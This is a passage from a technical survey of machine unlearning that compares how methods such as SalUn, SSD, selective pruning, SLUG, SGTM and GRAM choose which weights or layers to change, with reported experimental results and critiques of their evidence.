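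SalUn assumes that networks are partly modular, so that some parts can be changed without disturbing the others. But a large forget gradient shows only that a weight affects the loss on the forget set. If the forget set is pictures of trucks, a weight that helps to detect edges in every picture may have a large gradient, and SalUn would select it. The retain loss then has to protect the other classes.

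### Fisher importance

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) also takes the rest of the data into account. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, start from the observation that networks memorise some training examples. They assume that specialised weights store these memories, while other weights store general features such as the shape of a person. Their measure of a weight's importance for a dataset D is

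F_i(D) = average over D of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²

These values form the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum of the loss, they approximate its second derivative, so a high value means that changing the weight would raise the loss quickly. Computing them requires only first derivatives. The formula squares each gradient before averaging so that gradients with opposite signs don't cancel. In a fully trained network, the gradients of different examples nearly cancel for each weight, so their plain average is a poor measure of the weight's importance.

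The crudest rule would set every weight with any importance for the forget set to zero. Foster and colleagues reject it because most weights have some importance for both sets, and deleting them would ruin the model. They instead select a weight only if

F_i(D_f) > α F_i(D)

where D_f is the forget set, D is the whole training set and α is a threshold. They then multiply each selected weight by

β = min(λ F_i(D) / F_i(D_f), 1)

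where λ controls the strength of the dampening. For ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets, they use α = 10 and λ = 1.

For example, suppose a weight of 0.40 has an importance of 0.030 for the forget set and 0.002 for the whole training set. The ratio is 15, which is above the threshold, so SSD selects the weight. It then multiplies the weight by β, which is 0.002 / 0.030, or about 0.067, and the weight shrinks to 0.027. If the weight's importance for the forget set were 0.018, the ratio would be 9, which is below the threshold, and the weight would stay at 0.40.

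Foster and colleagues chose to dampen weights rather than delete them so that a weight just above the threshold would shrink less than one far above it. With these settings, though, dampening differs little from deletion. Any selected weight loses at least 90% of its value, while a weight just below the threshold loses nothing. For a face-recognition dataset they use α = 50 and λ = 0.1, which nearly deletes each selected weight, leaving less than 0.2% of its value.

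If the forget set is compared with the whole training set instead of the retain set, the developer can compute F_i(D) once, store it and discard the training data. Each later request then needs only the forget set. In one test, this reduced SSD's own computing time by 84%. But it also limits the ratio F_i(D_f)/F_i(D). If the forget set has n_f of the N training examples, F_i(D) is at least (n_f/N) F_i(D_f), so the ratio cannot exceed N/n_f. One class of CIFAR-10 is a tenth of the data, so by this formula no weight could pass a threshold of ten. Foster and colleagues tested class removal on datasets with at least 20 classes, where the limit is higher.

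SSD needs no training steps. To remove the rocket class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it changed 1.7% of the weights. Forget accuracy fell from 80.9% to zero and retain accuracy from 76.3% to 74.5%. This took about 120 seconds, compared with 1,805 for retraining. However, SSD does not repair the damage to retain accuracy. Foster and colleagues warn that retain accuracy will eventually decline after enough requests, and sooner if α and λ are badly chosen.

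Later work has mostly changed how SSD sets its threshold and strength:

- *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (2024) calculates α automatically for each request and fixes λ at one.
- A loss-free variant, which *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes, divides each weight's ratio by the largest ratio in its layer. This stops layers with naturally large gradients from dominating the selection.
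- *FiCABU* (2025) varies the dampening with depth, so that it is stronger where class-specific features reside and weaker in the early layers. Forget accuracy still fell to the level of guessing, and retain accuracy held up better than under plain SSD.

The rule needed more adjustment to work on language models. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) replaced the classification loss with the log-perplexity of text, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it, and searched thresholds from 0.1 to 5. A threshold below one admits weights that matter more to the retain set than to the forget set, which defeats the rule's original purpose. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) still uses the 2023 settings, a threshold of ten and a coefficient of one, to remove single records.

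### Neuron selection

Selective pruning removes whole neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, designed it to take a broad skill, such as programming, out of a language model. These models alternate attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A feed-forward layer computes

W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

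where x is its input and σ is a function that sets most values to zero or close to it. Each entry of the vector that σ produces is one neuron.

Pochinkov and Schoots observe that a typical neuron is near zero for most inputs and departs from zero only when it has something to contribute. They therefore measure its importance for a dataset by its average absolute activation. They also tried the share of inputs on which it is positive, its root mean square and its standard deviation, but the average absolute value was the most reliable. The score of a neuron n is

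score(n) = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means that the neuron is active on code, for example, and quiet on ordinary text. Pruning sets all of its incoming and outgoing weights to zero, along with its bias.

In the main experiments, Pochinkov and Schoots pruned 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each step, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a removed part. Recomputing gave slightly better results than pruning everything at once. The scores are computed from activations, without gradients, and all the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card.

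On OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, pruning could reduce accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on general text, or by about 80% on code and 20% on general text. Separating Python from other programming languages was harder. The method can only be as selective as the network is specialised, which varies between networks. Pochinkov and Schoots measured the largest difference that pruning could produce between the loss of accuracy on code and the loss on general text. In OPT-1.3B, this difference was 59.6 percentage points when they pruned feed-forward neurons and only 28.4 when they pruned attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 46.2 and 46.6.

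Pochinkov and Schoots suggest dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step, as one possible explanation. OPT was trained with dropout and Pythia was not, but with so few models, which also differ in other ways, this is still a conjecture. They also expect pruning to remove a skill more thoroughly than methods that hide it, but they did not run a relearning test because of the resources it would need.

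### Layer selection by mutual information

Methods that act on activations often work at one layer, which designers have usually chosen by running the unlearning at several layers and keeping the best result. *FALCON* (Hu, Huang et al., 2025) chooses the layer of a language model before unlearning starts. It picks the layer where the forget set and the retain set are least entangled, on the assumption that an update there will interfere least with the retain set.

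Let F and R be the forget-set and retain-set activations at one layer. The entropy of a continuous variable A with probability density p is

H(A) = −∫ p(a) log p(a) da

which is larger when the values are more spread out. The mutual information between F and R is

I(F; R) = H(F) + H(R) − H(F, R)

where H(F, R) is the entropy of the two taken together. If knowing one says nothing about the other, the joint entropy equals the sum of the separate ones and the mutual information is zero. The more they share, the higher it is.

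Nobody knows the true density of a layer's activations, so Hu and colleagues estimate it from N samples a_1, …, a_N by placing a smooth bump on each one. For activations with d dimensions, the estimate is

p(a) = (1 / (N h^d)) Σ K((a − a_n) / h)

The kernel K is a Gaussian, and the bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. They set it by Scott's rule, h = σ N^(−1/(d+4)), where σ is now the standard deviation of the data. Before this step, principal component analysis compresses the activations to the fewest directions that keep at least 95% of their variance. They repeat the estimate for every layer and choose

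l* = argmin over l of I(F^(l); R^(l))

If the forget set covers several domains, such as biology and cybersecurity, Hu and colleagues add up each domain's mutual information with the retain set, then add η times the mutual information between every pair of forget domains, where η is a weighting constant. They choose the layer that minimises this total, so a positive η favours layers where the domains share little with one another. Yet they describe the chosen layer as one where the domains overlap more, which would let a single update work for all of them.

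The procedure needs only forward passes and a density estimate per layer, so it takes much less compute than unlearning at every layer in turn. However, the density estimate is unreliable in high dimensions. With 1,000 samples, Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of about 0.32σ in two dimensions but 0.94σ in 100 dimensions. Each kernel is then nearly as wide as the data, so the estimate loses fine structure. Computing joint entropy also requires pairing forget-set examples with retain-set examples, and the score is informative only if the paired examples are related in some way. If the pairs are random, F and R are independent and their true mutual information is zero at every layer, so any differences between layers would come from estimation error.

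FALCON then trains the weights of the chosen layer, combining activation separation with gradient projection.

### One layer and one step

Single Layer Unlearning Gradient (SLUG) uses gradients to choose a layer and then updates it only once. Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, developed it for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and for image generators and vision-language models that contain CLIP encoders. They compute two scores for each layer l, with weights θ_l, forget gradient g_f and retain gradient g_r:

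importance(l) = ‖g_f‖ / ‖θ_l‖

alignment(l) = cos(g_f, g_r)

High importance means that the forget gradient is large relative to the layer's weights. Alignment near zero between the forget and retain gradients limits damage to what the model should retain. Orthogonal gradient projection forces the product g_f · g_r to zero, whereas SLUG selects a layer where it is already small. The layer with the highest importance rarely has the alignment closest to zero, so SLUG chooses from the Pareto front, the layers that no other layer beats on both scores.

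The update moves the layer in a straight line along the forget gradient, computed at the original weights. Cai and colleagues choose the step length by binary search, trying ten lengths and checking forgetting and general accuracy after each. They never recompute the gradient, so the method works only if the original direction remains good for the whole distance. In their tests on CLIP, recomputing the gradient at every step gave no advantage and required early stopping.

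One experiment removed celebrity identities from CLIP, then measured its accuracy on those identities (forget accuracy), on other celebrities, and on ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects. SLUG reduced forget accuracy from 73.1% to zero, while ImageNet accuracy slipped from 60.1% to 60.0% and accuracy on other celebrities from 61.4% to 58.3%. SSD also reduced forget accuracy to zero, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 51.8% and accuracy on other celebrities to 36.0%. SalUn, at the better of two learning rates, left forget accuracy at 3.3% and accuracy on other celebrities at 55.8%. Part of SLUG's lead may come from a tuning advantage, since its ten trials used 5% of the test set to choose the step.

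### Four choices within selection

These methods each combine four decisions that a designer could make separately.

| Method | Unit | Criterion | When it scores | Treatment of the chosen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Weight | Forget gradient | Once, before training | Retrain |
| SSD | Weight | Forget importance relative to the whole training set | Once per request | Shrink |
| Selective pruning | Neuron | Forget activity relative to retain activity | After every pruning step | Delete |
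| FALCON | Layer | Overlap between forget and retain activations | Once, before training | Retrain |
| SLUG | Layer | Size of the forget gradient and its angle to the retain gradient | Once, before the update | Move one step |

Methods that select the same kind of unit can score it differently. Selective pruning scores neurons by their activity, while DEPN, another pruning method, scores them by the accumulated gradient of private information, as described in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025). Image classifiers also have channels, which are larger than a neuron but smaller than a layer. Each channel is a group of weights that detects one feature across a whole picture. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tested a rule that selects channels for one forget-set example at a time. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, adds up the magnitudes within each channel,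 resets the highest-scoring channel, and repeats until the model misclassifies the example. The final mask covers every channel selected for any example. Treating examples one at a time makes the rule much slower than SalUn, which processes them in batches.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead restricts the update by freezing a weight matrix W and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of eight, it trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An adapter limits the directions in which W can move, but it doesn't select particular weights, because the product BA can change every entry of W.

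*WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested adapters on TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Using gradient ascent with a retain loss, the adapter scored 0.32 on the paper's average of four forgetting measures, compared with 0.52 for updating all the weights and 0.24 for the original model. With NPO, the damped form of gradient ascent, the adapter scored 0.94 and updating all the weights scored 0.96. How much an adapter limits forgetting therefore depends heavily on the forget loss.

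### Forget importance alone, or relative to the retain set

A criterion based only on the forget set will often select weights that also matter for the rest of the data. *Learning with Unlearning* ranked the weights of a small CIFAR-10 classifier by Fisher importance, once using only the forget set and once using only the retain set. Forget accuracy after unlearning was 41.6% with the forget-set ranking and 42.4% with the retain-set ranking. Such similar results would be expected if the two rankings overlap heavily.

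SSD and selective pruning divide each weight's forget importance by its retain importance. This addresses the overlap between the two but ignores their absolute size. A weight with a forget importance of 0.000002 and a retain importance of 0.0000001 has a ratio of 20 and passes SSD's threshold, even though changing it would barely affect the model.

Ratios of averaged gradients have another weakness. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, rank the layers of a language model by

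‖g_f‖ / (‖g_r‖ + ε)

where both gradients are averages over a batch of examples. If the forget and retain sets together make up the training data, and training has reached an exact minimum, the two average gradients cancel in every layer and the ratio is the same everywhere. Differences between layers then depend on training having stopped short of the minimum and on which examples happen to be in the batch. SSD avoids this because it squares the gradients first.

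Jia and colleagues combine the two gradients in a score for single weights in language models. They estimate how much the forget loss would change if someone scaled a weight slightly and the model then readjusted to keep its retain loss at a minimum. To make the calculation practical, they assume that the retain loss curves equally in every direction, with curvature γ. The result is

S_i = θ_i g_f,i − (1/γ) g_r,i g_f,i

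The first term is the direct effect of scaling the weight, and the second is the effect of the readjustment. Jia and colleagues update only the weights whose scores are largest in magnitude. For each task, they search for the best share of weights to update.

γ is set to 10⁻⁶ for TOFU and WMDP, but to 10⁴ for removing the Harry Potter books and 10⁶ for reducing toxic language. These extremes make the same formula select weights by two different criteria. At 10⁶ the second term is negligible, so the score is roughly the weight multiplied by its forget gradient. At 10⁻⁶ the second term is multiplied by a million and probably dominates, so the highest scores go to weights with large gradients on both sets, many of which SSD would leave unchanged.

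### Fixed or recomputed

Scores can change as the network is updated. SalUn computes its mask before the first update, so its ranking may be out of date by the last one. Selective pruning avoids this by rescoring as the network changes, which takes little compute because it needs only activations.

Ranjan and colleagues rank the layers once, start by updating a few of the highest-ranked, and add the next one only if the model still reproduces too much of the forget set. On TOFU questions with Llama-3.2-1B and gradient ascent, this reduced memorisation from 5.8 to 3.0 on a ten-point scale. Gradient ascent with a retain loss on the whole network reduced it to 4.2. SURE, an earlier method, reduced it further, to 2.1, but lowered the retain-set score from 2.9 to 2.0, compared with 2.4 for their method.

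Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, question whether one layer can suit a whole forget set. They compared a language model trained on all of TOFU's authors with one not trained on the authors to be forgotten. The second model predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget-set answers, many of which are ordinary words. When they replaced one of its activations with the corresponding activation from the first model, it predicted all the tokens. An intermediate layer of the first model had therefore already determined the next token, and later layers only had to convert it into output. The depth of this layer varied widely from token to token.

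TULIP estimates this depth separately for each input. It applies the model's output matrix to every layer's activation and finds the earliest layer from which the correct token remains ranked first. The forget loss acts on that layer's activation, so its gradient reaches only the weights up to that layer. After unlearning twenty authors, Llama-3.1-8B had a forget quality of 0.72 with TULIP and 0.04 with RMU, which uses a fixed layer. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the scores were 0.16 for TULIP, 0.10 for RMU and 0.37 for LUNAR, another fixed-layer method. These methods also use different losses, but Kim and colleagues report that adding their layer choice to existing methods improves them too.

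### Retrained, shrunk or deleted

Retraining the chosen weights lets a retain loss correct mistakes in the selection, but it requires retain data and more computation. Shrinking or deleting them is quick because it needs no training, but any mistake stays in the model. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues combine the two in Deletion by Example Localization (DEL), which resets the chosen weights to new initial values and then fine-tunes them. DEL therefore discards the old values before training, whereas SalUn starts training from them and may not move the weights far.

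Small changes can also disappear when a developer compresses the model by quantisation, which stores each weight as the nearest multiple of some step size. With a step of 0.1, an update from 0.52 to 0.54 has no effect, because both values round to 0.5. Ranjan and colleagues argue that concentrating the update in a few layers makes the individual changes larger and more likely to survive. In their tests at 8-bit and 4-bit precision, their method suppressed memorised text better than rival methods did.

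## Does it matter which parameters are chosen?

Every selection rule is based on the assumption that changing some weights works better than changing others. The direct test is to train a randomly selected set of weights instead, keeping the loss, the data and the number of trainable weights the same. Habbati and colleagues ran this test on SalUn in July 2026.

### Chosen weights against random ones

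The experiment removed one class at a time from a ResNet-18, using random labelling with a retain loss for ten epochs. It used the settings that SalUn's developers released for CIFAR-10. The saliency and Fisher masks each allowed updates only to the highest-scoring half of the weights. A random mask allowed updates to a random half, and a final version updated every weight. Habbati and colleagues also reset the optimiser's momentum for frozen weights at every step, because momentum from earlier updates could otherwise have moved them. They ran each version on ten classes from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three random seeds per class.

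| Model | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-10 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask (SalUn) | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the four versions were within one point of each other and passed the equivalence test at the five-point margin. All were more than 50 points above the retrained model, even though forget accuracy had fallen to zero. Mask size made no clear difference either. The researchers let 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights change on three classes from each dataset, and saliency had no consistent advantage at any size.

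On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery was too noisy to show whether the choice of mask matters, but linear probe results differed by at most 0.6 points between masks. The five-point equivalence margin is very wide for this probe, which identified the forgotten class in 92.5% of cases after SalUn and 87.4% after retraining, a gap of only 5.1 points. The small measured differences are therefore better evidence that the masks perform alike than the formal equivalence result is.

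The labels in this experiment may not have been random. After unlearning, the network classified most aeroplanes as automobiles, most automobiles as birds, and so on through the ten CIFAR-10 classes to trucks, which it classified as aeroplanes. Each class moved to the next one in alphabetical order under the saliency, random and full updates alike. The same is true of all six CIFAR-100 classes on which those three updates agreed. Habbati and colleagues attribute the pattern to the geometry of the network's activations, but it is much more likely that the code gave every picture the next label in the list. The comparison between masks would still be fair, because they all had the same labels. But the 93% recovery might not carry over to truly random labels, since training a whole class towards one wrong label does little to scatter it.

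### Two proposed explanations

Habbati and colleagues first attribute the result to where the gradient is largest. ResNet-18 has an input layer, four successive groups of layers and an output layer. Before any mask is applied, the last two groups and the output layer account for about 92% of the forget gradient's energy (the sum of its squared entries) on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100. If most of the update goes to the same late layers under every mask, the choice of mask can do little to change the result.

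But the reported mask sizes imply that these layers also hold about 94% of the network's weights, so 92% of the energy is roughly what an even spread would give. A random mask also puts about 94% of its weights there, slightly more than the saliency mask does. The update itself follows the gradient of the random-labelling loss, which has about 99% of its energy in these layers on CIFAR-10 but only 89% on CIFAR-100. The retain gradient is distributed similarly to the forget gradient, with about 95% of its energy in these layers on CIFAR-10 and 79% on CIFAR-100. All the masks act mainly on late layers largely because ResNet-18 has few weights anywhere else.

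The second explanation is that saliency masks are not specific to the class being forgotten. Habbati and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of masks with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Two independent random masks that each select half of the weights have an expected index of 1/3. On CIFAR-10, masks for two different classes averaged 0.397, and a forget-class mask and a retain-set mask averaged 0.395. They conclude from these results that SalUn would select largely the same weights for any class.

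The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. An index of 0.397 means that the masks for two classes share about 57% of their selected weights, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. By contrast, the saliency and Fisher masks for the same class had an index of 0.83, meaning they shared about 91%. The selection depends heavily on the pictures used to compute it, and much less on which of these two formulas scores the weights. In the ablation, these differences had no visible effect on the outcome.

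In another comparison, in the paper's appendix, the saliency mask's overlap with a fresh random mask equals the chance value at every mask size. This is true of any fixed mask, however well chosen, so it is no evidence about saliency.

### Forgetting without the last layers

If forgetting depends on the late layers, as the gradient explanation implies, an update that cannot change them should fail. Habbati and colleagues tested this by freezing the last group of layers and the output layer, which left 24.8% of the weights free to change, and running the same procedure again.

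| Model | Forget accuracy | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-10 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers only | 0–4% | 96.8% | 92.2% | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| SalUn | 0% | 98.0% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Retrained | 0% | 91.8% | 87.4% | 41.5% | 25.5% |

The model stopped predicting the forgotten class in all 60 runs, and retain accuracy stayed level with the retrained model's. Forgetting took a little longer, at a median of two or three epochs on CIFAR-100 instead of one. These results refuted the first explanation's claim that forgetting at the output requires changing the late layers. Changing early weights alters the activations that later layers receive, so the model can stop predicting a class even when the layers that produce the prediction are frozen.

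The choice of layers did affect prototype recovery on CIFAR-100. The original model scored 67.9%, and early-layer updates reduced this only to 59.0%. Updates that could change the last group brought it to the retrained model's level. The linear probe's results hardly changed in either case. An auditor who measured only prototype recovery would therefore conclude that SalUn had matched retraining, although a linear classifier could still pick out the class as easily as after the early-layer update.

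The researchers' 92% figure for late layers includes the third group of layers, which remained trainable in the test and carries about 9% of the gradient energy on CIFAR-10. The refutation therefore applies only to the fourth group and the output layer.

All these results come from removing whole classes from one small convolutional network, using one forget loss. They don't show whether selection matters for individual records, other losses or language models.

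### Gains from localisation in image classifiers

Some evidence suggests the opposite. In December 2024, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues compared their own selection rule, the one used in DEL, with SalUn's rule and with the slower rule that treats one example at a time. The forget set was half of the images from two CIFAR-10 classes, so a retrained model would still recognise many of them. Each rule chose about 16% of the weights of a ResNet-18. The researchers reset those weights and then fine-tuned them on the retain set. For each chosen mask, they also drew a random mask that matched its number of weights or channels in each layer.

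| Selection rule | Excess forget accuracy, chosen mask | Excess forget accuracy, random mask | Test accuracy lost, chosen mask | Test accuracy lost, random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example at a time | 13.3 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| SalUn's rule | 8.3 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| DEL's rule | 2.9 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

The figures are percentage-point differences from the retrained model. Each chosen mask brought forget accuracy five or six points closer to the retrained model's than its random counterpart did. The two masks in each pair had the same distribution across layers, so the gain must come from which weights were chosen within each layer.

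The chosen masks also reduced test accuracy more in every case. Resetting more influential weights should cause both more forgetting and more damage, so some of the gain may come from a stronger update. A comparison at equal test accuracy would show how much. The extra loss was small for DEL's rule, at 0.7 points of test accuracy for 5.7 points of forgetting.

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also report better results on a membership inference attack, but this adds almost no independent evidence. The attack uses only the predicted class, and in all six comparisons the gap between the unlearned and retrained models on the attack was within about half a point of their gap in forget accuracy. DEL also did better than other unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 under a stronger attack that used the model's confidence. But on a vision transformer trained to read house numbers, ordinary fine-tuning of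 the whole network did better under the stronger attack than any localised method when the forget set was a random sample.

The gains are therefore in outputs and in privacy tests based on outputs. The researchers did not measure whether the activations still held the information, whereas Habbati and colleagues did and found their masks equivalent. Both results can be true. In the class-removal experiments, a random mask already brought forget accuracy to zero, the retrained model's level, so a better mask could not improve the output further. The experiments also differ in how many weights they freed and in whether they reset or relabelled.

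In experiments by Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, tailoring the selection to the forget set helped more when that set differed from the rest of the data. They compared their own rule, which uses the forget set, with ranking channels by the size of their weights alone. When the forget set was a random tenth of the training data, forget accuracy ended 0.7 points from the retrained model's with their rule and 1.3 points away with the weight ranking. When the forget set was drawn from two classes, the gaps were 1.6 and 6.0 points.

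### Language models with a known storage site

Doubts about localisation in language models began with research on editing, which replaces a stored fact instead of removing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that a fact could be changed by editing weights in a different place from where existing methods located it. So a method might find where a fact is stored and still not help in choosing where to edit.

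Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested the same idea on unlearning. They used NPO to remove twenty TOFU authors from two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They let only a tenth of the feed-forward neurons' outgoing weight vectors change, and chose these either at random or by one of three published rules. To compare whole runs instead of single stopping points, they plotted forgetting against retention and measured the area under the curve. On Llama-3.1-8B, random selection scored 0.529 and the best rule, adapted from WAGLE, scored 0.525. On OLMo2-7B, random selection scored 0.582, against 0.542 for the best rule. Two of the rules normally select single weights or adapter modules instead of weight vectors, so the test may understate how well they work.

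Poor results could mean that the rules select the wrong parameters. Lee and colleagues ruled out this explanation by controlling which parameters could change as the model learned the forget set. They first fine-tuned a model on the retain set, then trained it on the forget set while allowing only a random tenth of the vectors to change. Everything the model learned from the forget set was therefore due to changes in those vectors. Finally, they unlearned the forget set by changing either the same vectors or an equally large random group of others.

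Knowing the storage site made no detectable difference with any of four unlearning methods on either model. The areas under the curve differed by 0.004 to 0.018 on average, and every p-value was above 0.3. With five runs per condition and no equivalence test, this doesn't prove that knowing the site has no effect, but any advantage in the overall trade-off was probably small. A forget loss that trained each feed-forward layer to reproduce the retained model's output, instead of changing the answers directly, gave a similar result.

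The location still carried information that these methods did not use. Learning the forget set changed only the chosen vectors, so copying back their old values would have restored the reference model exactly. No change elsewhere could do that, however well it suppressed the answers. The experiment measured forgetting only through the model's outputs, so it could not show whether the original vectors still held the information.

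In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) addressed this by testing how easily the information comes back. They continued pretraining models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups. Each group's details could update only that group's random 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. Three groups then formed the forget set. An unlearning method's precision is the probability that a weight the forget set's details could update shows a stronger sign of change than a weight they could not, with 0.5 expected by chance.

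On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO had the highest precision of three published methods, at 0.515. It still reduced the share of answer tokens that the model reproduced correctly to 17.7%. OracleGrad, which is given the true storage site, had a precision of 0.915 and reduced that share to 1.6%. For phone numbers, however, the share was 6.3% after OracleGrad, compared with 1.7% after SimNPO and 1.5% after MemFlex, which selects modules by their gradients.

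Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other invented people's details and asked for the forgotten details up to 200 times per person. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO protected phone and driver's licence numbers equally well. They take this as evidence that precise targeting removes information more thoroughly. But OracleGrad combines the true mask with gradient ascent and a retain loss, while the other methods use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. To isolate it, they would need to run the same loss with the true mask, a random mask and no mask, and then repeat the attack.

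*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests why the choice of parameters might matter more under attack than in ordinary use. It distinguishes the layers where a language model looks up a fact from the later components that extract it for the answer. Editing the extraction components may block one route to the fact but leave it in the activations, where an attacker could reach it another way. To find the lookup layers for facts about sport, the researchers trained linear probes on successive layers and checked where the probes began to identify the correct sport. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues report, in their summary of an earlier version of the paper, that targeting the lookup layers worked better than updating the whole model, while choosing components by their effect on the output worked no better and sometimes worse.

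### Choosing the weights before training

A developer who knows in advance what it may want to remove can avoid the search altogether by deciding where the model will store it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) for this purpose. It reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every block of a language model, and treats the training text in three ways:

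- For text labelled as belonging to the restricted domain, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn from the error.
- For text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are set to zero during the prediction, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole model normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently. The method changes pretraining, so it cannot help with a deletion request about a model that already exists.

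The main experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, and SGTM reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each block. Shilov and colleagues compared it with two models trained on filtered text. The weaker filter left out only the biology articles, and the stricter one also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, SGTM was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. It kept more knowledge of the related subjects than the strict filter did, but less than the weaker one. SGTM also slowed learning by the equivalent of losing about 5% of the training compute.

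The relearning test fine-tuned every weight on equal parts biology and other text until the model predicted biology text as well as a model trained without filtering.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning undid RMU, which is applied to a finished model, in a seventh of the steps it took to undo SGTM. SGTM's small lead over the weak filter is less certain, because the SGTM model started with slightly worse general performance. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match SGTM's general performance, the two relearning curves converged in the later stages.

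SGTM could do better than filtering because some biology appears in articles that carry other labels. A filter leaves those passages in the training data, and the model learns from them. Under SGTM, once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the subject tends to update them most. In a smaller experiment on children's stories in English and Spanish, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though even the largest was far smaller than commercial models. The main measurements all test how well a model predicts text, and someone could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

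*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the approach to several domains at once. Its method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), gives each domain a module, which is a separate group of neurons added to every feed-forward layer. Text from a domain trains that domain's module, while the general weights stay frozen for some or all of that training. Developers can then delete a module to remove the capability, or keep it for trusted users. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes this joint work with AE Studio, a single training run with four modules gave sixteen possible configurations.

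In a model with 800 million parameters, GRAM's modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting them worked nearly as well as filtering the material out of the training data, and the removal withstood further training about as well. The same further training restored almost all of the knowledge removed by MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training. GRAM performed about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

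Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with a simpler method, which did about as well in the main tests. They trained a model on filtered data and then taught it each restricted domain through a separate low-rank adapter that they could delete. GRAM was better when several modules were active together, because adding several adapters together made performance worse in every domain. GRAM also removed capabilities more completely than adapters or filtering when half of the training data had no labels.

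Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production Claude models or tested it at the scale of its largest ones. It also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, even if the developer chooses the weights before training.

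## How do methods separate forget-set activations from retain-set activations?

Activation separation differs from parameter selection in that it changes the loss, applying it to a hidden layer instead of the model's answers. The methods differ mainly in the target they move forget-set activations towards.

### RMU and its random target

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced alongside its test questions, gives every forget-set token the same random target. Let h(t) be the activation that the model computes at a chosen layer for token t, and let h₀(t) be the original model's activation for the same token. The two losses are

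L_f = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c u‖²

L_r = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

and training minimises L_f + λ L_r. To make u, the developer draws each entry at random between 0 and 1 and rescales the vector to length one. It then stays the same throughout training. The constant c sets the length of the target.

Both losses are computed from the activations of a single layer, ℓ. The update changes only the feed-forward weights of that layer and the two before it, which saves memory. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, the settings selected through a search were ℓ = 7, c = 6.5 and λ = 1,200. For the larger Yi-34B, they were ℓ = 15, c = 300 and λ = 350.

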